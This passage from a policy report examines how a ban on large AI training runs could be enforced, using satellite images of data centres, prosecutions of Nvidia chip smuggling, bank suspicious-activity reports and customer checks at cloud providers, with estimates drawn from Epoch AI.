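For companies other than the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other losses raise the whole site's power needs to as much as 1.4 times the IT power, which gives about 195 MW. Factories vary widely, but if a medium-sized one draws 5 MW, xAI's first 100,000 chips needed as much electricity as 39 of them. Some heavy industry, such as aluminium smelting, uses as much, so an investigator could not identify a data centre from its electricity demand alone, but could tell it from a smelter by its hundreds of identical cooling fans.

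If the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI measures the fans and cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the power and then the number of chips. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Colossus 2 it counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX's filing gave 210 MW for the first group of chips. The match is encouraging, although Epoch AI also used the filing to refine its timeline.

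Larger mistakes happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Finding a site is harder than measuring it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large American sites and does not try to list everything, so this figure is not a detection rate. Epoch AI finds most sites through news, company announcements and other public sources, and warns that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing. A secret developer would issue no announcements, so investigators would have to search whole regions for the same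 physical signs.

### What the chips are computing

Nothing outside the building reveals whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let its competitor Anthropic use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of the world's largest data centres, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major changes at the site since February. Outsiders knew of the apparent switch from one AI company to another only because the companies announced it.

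Even the amount of computing is uncertain. Cooling equipment indicates how many chips a site can support, but not how many are in use. When workers removed some chillers from Colossus 1 in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000. It raised the estimate again in November because it expected a new substation to come into use. An outsider could not tell from these estimates whether a particular training run had continued, paused or finished. Thermal images of turbines can confirm that a site is using power, but not how much training it has done. To establish that a developer had passed a legal threshold, investigators would need internal records, a witness or an inspection.

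### What money could buy

Musk's companies could buy land quickly, including a disused power plant in a state whose regulator was willing to exempt the turbines. They could also afford lawyers to contest every stage of a case in which the daily penalties were small compared with the value of the electricity. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint, which have a capacity of 495 MW, would support around $15 million of revenue a day.

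xAI had business and political support. In a statement, the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local chamber of commerce, credited the 2025 permit to the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment". Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court on xAI's behalf. The EPA had taken no action over Southaven by April 2026, according to *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee summary of a letter from a senator critical of the project.

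In June the federal government asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit and have it dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that enforcing the Clean Air Act was ultimately the government's decision, and that cutting off power from the turbines would threaten national security. In an attached declaration, a Pentagon official said the armed forces relied on xAI's model, Grok. The court rejected the request on 19 October, eleven days before it rejected xAI's own.

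Most of this support depended on the project being public. Officials could defend xAI in court because it offered investment, tax revenue and a model that the Pentagon was openly buying. They could hardly defend a project that broke a ban in the same way, although a government that wanted the model could still protect its developer quietly. The October rulings also show why it matters that campaigners can go to court without the government's approval. In a country where they can't, the support of the governor and the Justice Department might have ended the matter.

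xAI's money did not hide the site. At Southaven the company wrapped the fence in black fabric and put up a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney could still see the stacks and the shimmer of their exhaust from the road, and neighbours could hear the turbines indoors. Hiding the turbines would not have hidden the cooling equipment. A rich owner who wanted secrecy would do better to build small. By Epoch AI's formula, the 1,000 H100s that could exceed the draft agreement's limit in a month need about 2 MW with cooling, less than half as much as the 5 MW factory.

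## Smuggled AI chips: the prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

Satellites may miss a small site, but its owner still has to get the chips. Smuggling cases offer the closest evidence of how hard that would be. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and private networks have moved them there without one. US prosecutors made four large cases public between November 2025 and October 2026. If their allegations are right, such networks can obtain thousands of chips and operate for well over a year before anyone is charged.

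Much of what prosecutors allege remains unproven. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counted eleven people charged in the four cases by 30 November 2026, two of whom had pleaded guilty. The $974 million in the title is a poor measure of the scale of the smuggling because it adds the money received in one case to the value of the hardware in the others.

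| Case | Alleged period | Public since | What had moved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 – November 2025 | November 2025 | 400 A100s | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 – May 2025 | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other people charged |
| Supermicro-linked, New York | October 2023 – December 2025 | March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of it allegedly sent on to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
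| Earthmade, California | 2023–2024 | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Owner charged |

### Four American cases

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the owners of Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal, used it as a front company, one that buys things for a hidden customer. They allegedly bought Nvidia chips from an electronics firm in Alabama and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments of A100s, an older model, got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the next two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 of the newer H200s.

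The 400 A100s are equivalent to only 126 H100s, by the conversion Epoch AI uses in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could still reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight months.

Alan Hao Hsu, the main defendant in the Houston case, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes about seven months of exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s under false shipping papers. KEDT (2025) reported that prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it had bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina.

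The $160 million figure probably overstates the value of what reached China. CyberScoop described the whole sum as sales to Chinese businesses, but the official figure includes attempted exports. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At about $31,000 each, those would be worth roughly $55 million, a third of the total. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash during the wider investigation. It also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Yuan allegedly discussed what story might persuade officials to release equipment they had already detained.

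The largest case involves insiders at the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which is not itself a defendant. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

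The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. New export rules were due on 13 May, and Liaw had allegedly texted an executive at the intermediary, "We need to speed these up", according to Fortune (2026). If the $510 million worth of servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they contained the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s, enough to train a model with 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

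Fortune reported that the intermediary was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million. Prosecutors allege that it had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was ordering. When Supermicro's compliance staff checked in August 2025, they recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines were already gone. In December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

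The audit failed because the staff only counted objects. It would have been much harder to fool an auditor who asked to see the servers running or checked whether the warehouse had enough electricity to run them.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give evidence if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the indictment became public. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before then.

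The delay was even longer in the Earthmade case. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owned a computer business near Los Angeles. He allegedly shipped servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest, with documents naming permitted customers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for $7.6 million. If the other servers cost the same and each held eight chips, as is common, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

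A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China, one of the few known times an insider revealed a scheme. When prosecutors announced the other three cases, they did not explain how they had first learned of them. They gathered evidence from stopped shipments, audits and cameras, but something else may have first raised suspicion.

### The money

The payments were large and went through ordinary financial channels. Wire transfers from China totaled more than $3.89 million in the Janford case and more than $50 million in Hsu's. Earthmade received over $176 million between January and October 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, an odd source of payment for computer servers. In the Supermicro-linked case, the money passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates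 diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Banks could therefore have noticed something unusual, but prosecutors have not said whether any did.

A secret developer might not leave the same financial trail. Much of this money crossed a border because the buyers were abroad. A wealthy person could pay a domestic supplier from a domestic account, and a company that already buys servers every month could add a few more to its usual order.

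### Taiwan and Megaspeed

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro employees, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang as the "central figure". It called this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. EconoTimes reported that 74 of the servers had allegedly reached China. At eight chips per server, those would hold nearly 600 B300s. If each B300 is worth at least as much as the slightly older B200 in Epoch AI's figures, these chips equal roughly 1,500 H100s, enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit in about three weeks.

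Suppliers are one of the main defences against a secret project, because they know their customers better than any regulator does. Corrupt insiders weaken this defence, since an employee who earns money from a sale can tell the buyer what the compliance department wants to see. Honest suppliers can also lose track of their machines. Faisal reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced machines found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer but said it did not know how they had got there.

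The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. If the other 50,000 went to China, this would be one of the largest known diversions. But the gap comes from press reporting rather than an indictment, and the chips could be in transit, in storage or lawfully resold. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI considers it possible that none, some or all of the 50,000 were diverted.

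### How much smuggling goes undetected

Adding up the allegations from indictments and the press, Epoch AI reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. The Supermicro-linked case contributes 141,000 of these and Megaspeed 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the total rests on two contested accounts. On the other hand, the count covers only smuggling that somebody found. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI needed a detection rate, the share of all violations that the authorities or journalists discover. It chose a median of about 25%, borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simplest calculation is:

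282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million

Epoch AI's own estimate is much lower, at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One reason is that it does not take every allegation at face value. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces everything by about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Taking the middle of each range, the 282,000 shrinks to about 153,000:

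(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The three numbers in brackets are for the Supermicro-linked case, Megaspeed and all the others. The table divides both totals by a range of detection rates.

| Detection rate | Allegations at face value (282,000) | After discounts (153,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

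The right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's estimate from the same evidence, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The results differ somewhat because Epoch AI's model draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input instead of using the middle one. Almost all the spread comes from the detection rate, and nobody has direct evidence of what that rate is. Epoch AI gives two different upper limits for it, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

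The full model also includes a second estimate, made from the other end of the trade. Reporters have interviewed dealers who sell banned chips inside China, which makes it possible to calculate:

smuggled chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips sold through dealers

If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips in 2024 and together handled 82% of the trade, all values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the total was about 146,000 chips. For both years together, the dealer method's median is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first, and arrived at 660,000. This average is closer to the higher figure because both methods allow for a small chance of a very large total, which pulls the average up.

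Other researchers have reached similar numbers, but the estimates are not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's dealer method follows theirs. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent, powerful models.

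Earthmade's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, but Epoch AI did not name the company among the cases it listed in April 2026. Roughly 8,500 chips could therefore have left the United States and stayed out of the best public count for at least 18 months. This case confirms that the known total was too low, though a single case is not enough to establish a detection rate.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. A secret developer would need far fewer chips. 1,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month, are about 0.15% of the estimated smuggled total, and 10,000 are about 1.5%.

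### What a secret developer would have to do differently

The smuggling networks were private, but they supplied a market that operated almost openly in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online, and a month later a dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The Chinese state tolerated the trade and may sometimes have been the customer. An FBI official has alleged that Lui sold his servers to the Chinese government.

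Under a ban that most governments enforced, dealers could not advertise, and buyers would have to find sellers while avoiding informants and undercover officers. Prices would presumably rise. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can already cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, $30 million worth of H100s would cost $45 million to $60 million. The extra cost would hardly matter to a billionaire, but it might to a small company. If one country still allowed resale, much of the current market could survive there.

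A smuggler's job also ends at delivery, while a developer has to gather the chips in one place, connect them with fast networking equipment, and supply power and cooling for weeks. Chips bought from a dozen dealers may be different models, which makes them harder to use in a single training run, and a buyer without a warranty cannot easily ask Nvidia for help when they fail. Large orders also attract attention. When a broker known as William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company, the size of the order prompted a visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled, so such a visit doesn't necessarily expose the buyer.

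Inspections would be easier for a secret developer than for the alleged Supermicro conspirators, who needed replicas because the real servers were in another country. A developer with a plausible business could show an inspector real, working servers at the address on the invoice. It would need to hide what the servers were computing, and an inspector who only verified that the chips were present would not discover that.

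A secret developer might not need to own chips. Epoch AI's estimate excludes Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally permit. CBS News found that some American firms with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). After a few such contracts, the manufacturer may no longer know who is using its chips.

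Slow detection also helps the developer. Epoch AI's detection rate includes smuggling that investigators discover years later, and it is fairly high partly because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Late discovery is still useful for punishing smugglers and estimating how many chips China has. But a developer with 1,000 H100s needs them for only a month. Even if the authorities always traced such purchases within two years, they would usually be too late to stop the training run. They could still seize the chips and prosecute the buyer, but someone might already have copied the model elsewhere.

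### Licences, location checks and rewards

Until recently, chips could be shipped from the United States to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, which made both countries convenient places to redirect them to other destinations. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence for export to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Officials will have to decide which buyers really qualify for this exemption, and the firms that CBS News described show why that may be difficult. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's announcement, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer, who will report to its chief executive and board.

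The rule lets officials question a buyer before the chips leave the country. It would do little against a developer inside the United States, who doesn't need to export chips. A ban on training would need similar checks on domestic sales.

Location checks would continue after the sale. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The software times a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, more than 3,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there that fast. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a busy network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses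 of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported chips.

Such checks might have exposed the Supermicro-linked scheme within days if they had covered its servers, because the replicas could not have responded and the originals were in the wrong country. They would reveal much less about a developer that kept its chips where it said they were. A delay of a few milliseconds cannot distinguish two buildings in the same city. The developer could also disconnect its cluster from the internet. Inspectors would then have to treat a thousand unresponsive chips as grounds for a visit, but many older chips lack the software to respond at all.

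People inside a scheme know what the chips are for, and a bill introduced in 2025 would pay them to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would give those who report export violations 10–30% of the resulting fines. An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine. All the large schemes needed help from brokers, warehouse workers, freight companies or sales staff, most of whom could earn far less than that by staying silent.

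A share of the fines is worth little, however, if the offender cannot pay. Hao Global had almost no assets, and a criminal group would try to keep its money out of reach. The reward would attract informants most when the offender is an established company or a billionaire with visible wealth. To attract informants against poorer offenders, a government would have to pay from a separate fund or from the value of the chips it seized. The bill also covers only exports, so an employee who reported a secret training run on legally bought domestic chips would need a different law to claim a reward.

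## Bank reports as a way to find hidden purchases

Banks must tell the government when a payment looks linked to crime. In the United States, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Since 2022, FinCEN has also asked banks to look for customers who evade export controls, and investigators could use the same method to look for secret purchases of AI hardware. In the chip-smuggling cases, millions of dollars crossed borders through ordinary accounts, so banks had a chance to notice the payments. A report can give investigators a name they did not have, but it rarely shows what the customer bought and may arrive months after the payment.

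### From a payment to an investigation

When a company opens an account, know-your-customer rules require the bank to find out who the company is, what it does and who its beneficial owners are, meaning the people who really own or control it. The bank can then compare payments with the business the company described.

Suppose a small property company pays $4 million to a server manufacturer. The bank's software may flag the payment because it is far larger than the company's usual ones. An analyst then reviews the account, looks the company up online and may ask it to explain the purchase. If the bank helped finance the trade, it may also hold export documents and a certificate naming the end user, according to *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the first request to banks. For a simple transfer, the bank may have little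 more than the names in the payment message.

If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report. It must file if it has reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal funds, has no apparent lawful purpose or uses the bank to facilitate a crime, including export-control evasion. The joint notice *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) sets out this test. Banks normally have 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect.

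The bank must not reveal to the customer that a report exists. Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that the bank may still ask what a payment is for or where the money came from, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An honest company can clear up the matter by answering, but the same questions would alert a secret developer to the bank's interest.

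A bank that suspects export-control evasion puts a special code in its report so that officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find it. BIS agents compare the report with their own enforcement records. They can then detain a shipment, open a criminal investigation or add a foreign company to the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending it controlled goods. Banks can also send a tip directly to BIS.

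A developer with 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in the 30 days a bank has to file a report. But the developer would first have to receive and install the chips, so a report about the deposit on the chip order would be much more useful to investigators than one about a later electricity bill.

### What the first 333 reports showed

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, covers the first year's results. It examines 333 reports, filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, that carried the code for evading export controls on Russia. Banks and similar institutions filed 96% of them. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, or about $3 million each. The total overstates what suspects spent because it includes attempted and unpaid transactions, as well as updates to earlier reports.

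The reports named 1,795 people and companies. The addresses given were most often in the United States (976), followed by Russia (322), China (130) and Hong Kong (126). American banks know American exporters best, so many of the leads concerned the seller or a middleman. A secret developer could therefore be exposed by its supplier's bank as well as its own.

FinCEN found several recurring patterns:

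- **A new payer for the same goods.** Russian companies paid an American maker of fluid-transfer parts until October 2022. Payments then began to arrive from a company in Central Asia.
- **Trade with no common thread.** An electronics retailer in the United Arab Emirates dealt with companies in unrelated businesses, in places as different as Estonia and the British Virgin Islands.
- **Related buyers.** Central Asian subsidiaries of Russian companies bought parts from suppliers that had previously dealt with their Russian relatives.
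- **Electronics.** Most of the companies in the reports had links to the electronics industry.

The payment details usually did not specify the product. The banks worked out a company's industry from customer checks, invoices and online research.

Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, said his staff had used the bank reports to start investigations and to add companies to the Entity List, according to FinCEN. Neither his statement nor the study shows how many reports led to a case, how many concerned innocent companies, or how much evasion banks missed, so the figure of 333 cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

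Banks probably missed a great deal. Kellerman's *Chasing the Smugglers* cites a Financial Times analysis that found about $1 billion of goods with both civilian and military uses had disappeared on the way from the European Union to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. This sum covers European trade, so it is not directly comparable with the sum in the American bank reports, but it shows how much can go undetected.

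Banks also file far more reports about crimes with obvious victims. Morrison Foerster's newsletter mentions a FinCEN study of 33,904 reports on suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, filed over 28 months. That is about 1,200 a month, compared with 27 a month for Russian export evasion. People who lose their savings may complain to their bank, but nobody involved in a successful smuggling deal or a secret training run would have a reason to.

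### Extending the search to AI chips

The joint notice of November 2023 extended the effort beyond Russia. It asked banks to mark reports about evasion anywhere in the world with the code FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, and told them to look closely at purchases of certain technologies, including AI chips and graphics processing units, the type of chip on which most developers train their models. Among its warning signs are:

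- a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business
- a company with little or no presence on the web
- a customer who will not say who owns the company or who will use the goods
- a price well above the market rate
- a last-minute change in the country or company a payment comes through.

FinCEN and BIS warned that no single sign is proof. A secret developer buying smuggled chips through a front company could show all five, but a legitimate AI start-up may also be new, have a bare website and place a large, urgent order.

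The notice remains in effect. In July 2026, FinCEN still listed the notice's code but listed no separate code for AI chips. No alert or notice in its June 2026 catalogue was devoted to the chips. The Commerce Department did publish guidance on AI-chip diversion in May 2025, with warning signs for data centres and cloud companies.

The most specific advice for banks comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster, whose *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends looking for payments from someone other than the listed buyer, and for new companies that make large payments soon after export rules change. In one case it describes, two defendants allegedly shipped chips to China through their California company, ALX Solutions, which was founded 20 days after the United States began to require licences for those chips. The advice is sensible, but banks have no duty to follow it.

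### What a secret purchase would look like

Buying 1,000 H100s would cost about $30 million, ten times the average amount in FinCEN's Russia reports. A bank would have good reason to question a payment that large from a new company with no revenue, but the same payment would look normal from an established cloud company.

Renting would be much harder to notice. Renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days costs between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. Many companies pay cloud bills of that size, and a bank cannot tell from the payment whether the customer is training a model or running a website.

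A front company would also need an owner on paper. Some governments keep beneficial-ownership registers, which record the people who own or control each company, so that a bank or an investigator can check what a customer claims. The United States began to collect this information in January 2024, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need to name only their non-American owners. An American billionaire could now set up an American company for the project without appearing in the federal register.

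Banks still have to ask their business customers about ownership, but those rules are changing too. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a revision was coming, and FinCEN proposed it on 17 November. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), says the changes concern the immigration status of owners and how often banks collect ownership information. The head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, said the proposal would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). Without a register, banks will find it harder to check the answers customers give them.

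### Eight real cases among a thousand alerts

Secret developers would be rare, and this makes any screening system produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 companies buy computing equipment or large cloud contracts, and that ten of them are doing so for illegal training. Suppose also that the banks' software catches 80% of the illicit buyers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

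illicit buyers caught = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 126 would be real. If each took a day to check, one analyst could check them all in four or five years, which a government could easily afford in order to find eight secret developers. But the alerts would be spread across many banks, most of which would never see a real case, and an analyst who has found a hundred innocent explanations in a row will expect the next alert to have one too.

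A second signal can sharply reduce the number of false alarms. For example, an electricity company might notice that a building uses far more power than its supposed business needs. Suppose this signal also catches 80% of illicit buyers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the banks'. If investigators pursue only the companies that both signals flag, they will find an average of 6.4 illicit buyers (8 × 0.80) and ten false alarms (1,000 × 0.01).

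| What investigators pursue | Illicit buyers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alerts alone | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both signals, with unrelated mistakes | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Both signals, if 30% of the banks' false alarms also set off the second | 6.4 | 300 | 2% |
| Either signal | 9.6 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

Requiring both signals means missing more real cases, an average of 3.6 instead of two. Most of the benefit also disappears if the same innocent companies set off both signals, as the third row shows. This is quite likely if the second signal is electricity use, because a legitimate AI start-up also buys many chips and uses a lot of power. A tip from an employee or a failed location check on a chip would be a better second signal, because an honest start-up has no particular reason to cause either.

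The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining many public signals, including company records, hardware purchases, shipping, building permits, energy use, job advertisements and satellite images. (AML stands for anti-money laundering.) The idea is untested, and the post calls it "very raw". Most of these signals would identify any new data centre, legal or not, so investigators would need a list of declared sites for comparison. A licensing system could provide that list.

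Starting with a smaller group also helps. If only 2,000 companies bought more than 100 AI chips each, and all ten illicit buyers were among them, the original test would produce eight real alerts and 20 false ones. Banks cannot narrow the search like this because, unlike chip sellers and cloud companies, they usually do not know what a customer is buying.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States apply know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power. These companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate how many FLOP a customer has used without looking at its code or data. When a customer approached a set threshold, the provider would have to:

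1. identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check the details against government registers
2. ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it
3. watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose
4. keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

Warning signs would include unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A cloud company also has an advantage over a chip seller, because it can cut the customer off at any time.

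Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at the level of models such as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP to train, so a secret developer could break the ban without triggering a check. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, but a lower one would cover many more customers, and part of the proposal's appeal was that it would burden only a few. The financial sector's checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

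The provider may also struggle to verify what the customer tells it, because serving a popular model can need as many chips as training one. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how a customer wants its chips connected, which tends to differ between training and serving. A customer could also split a project between accounts or providers, much as bank customers have split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information, although American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another.

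The history of banking suggests that such reporting duties need to be enforced with penalties. American banks largely neglected theirs from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

American law has adopted only parts of the idea, mostly to keep computing power from China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. This was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a separate scheme from October 2024 let foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but might require them to give officials detailed information about their customers. In January 2026 Commerce made customer checks a condition for selling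 some older AI chips to China. The same month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The most recent step is the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which also added the licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number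 of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, so a threshold this low could catch training runs close to the draft agreement's limit. But the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it is computing, so it would not affect an American or European billionaire who rented the same chips. Egan and Heim proposed requiring American cloud companies to investigate their domestic customers, but none of these measures does so. A developer that owned its chips would have no cloud company to check it.

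### Objections and replies

**Banks cannot judge technical goods.** Kellerman makes this case by imagining a compliance officer at a mid-sized bank. Her software cannot read blurry shipping documents, its list of controlled goods is out of date, and hundreds of customer reviews are overdue. He argues that thousands of real banks lack even basic controls. But a bank can notice that a property company has no use for $4 million of servers without recognising an AI chip, and BIS could use reports that did not name the product. This approach works against front companies but not against a developer whose declared business is computing. Kellerman mentions a proposal to rely on marine insurers instead. The insurer of a secret data centre's equipment might likewise know more than the bank.

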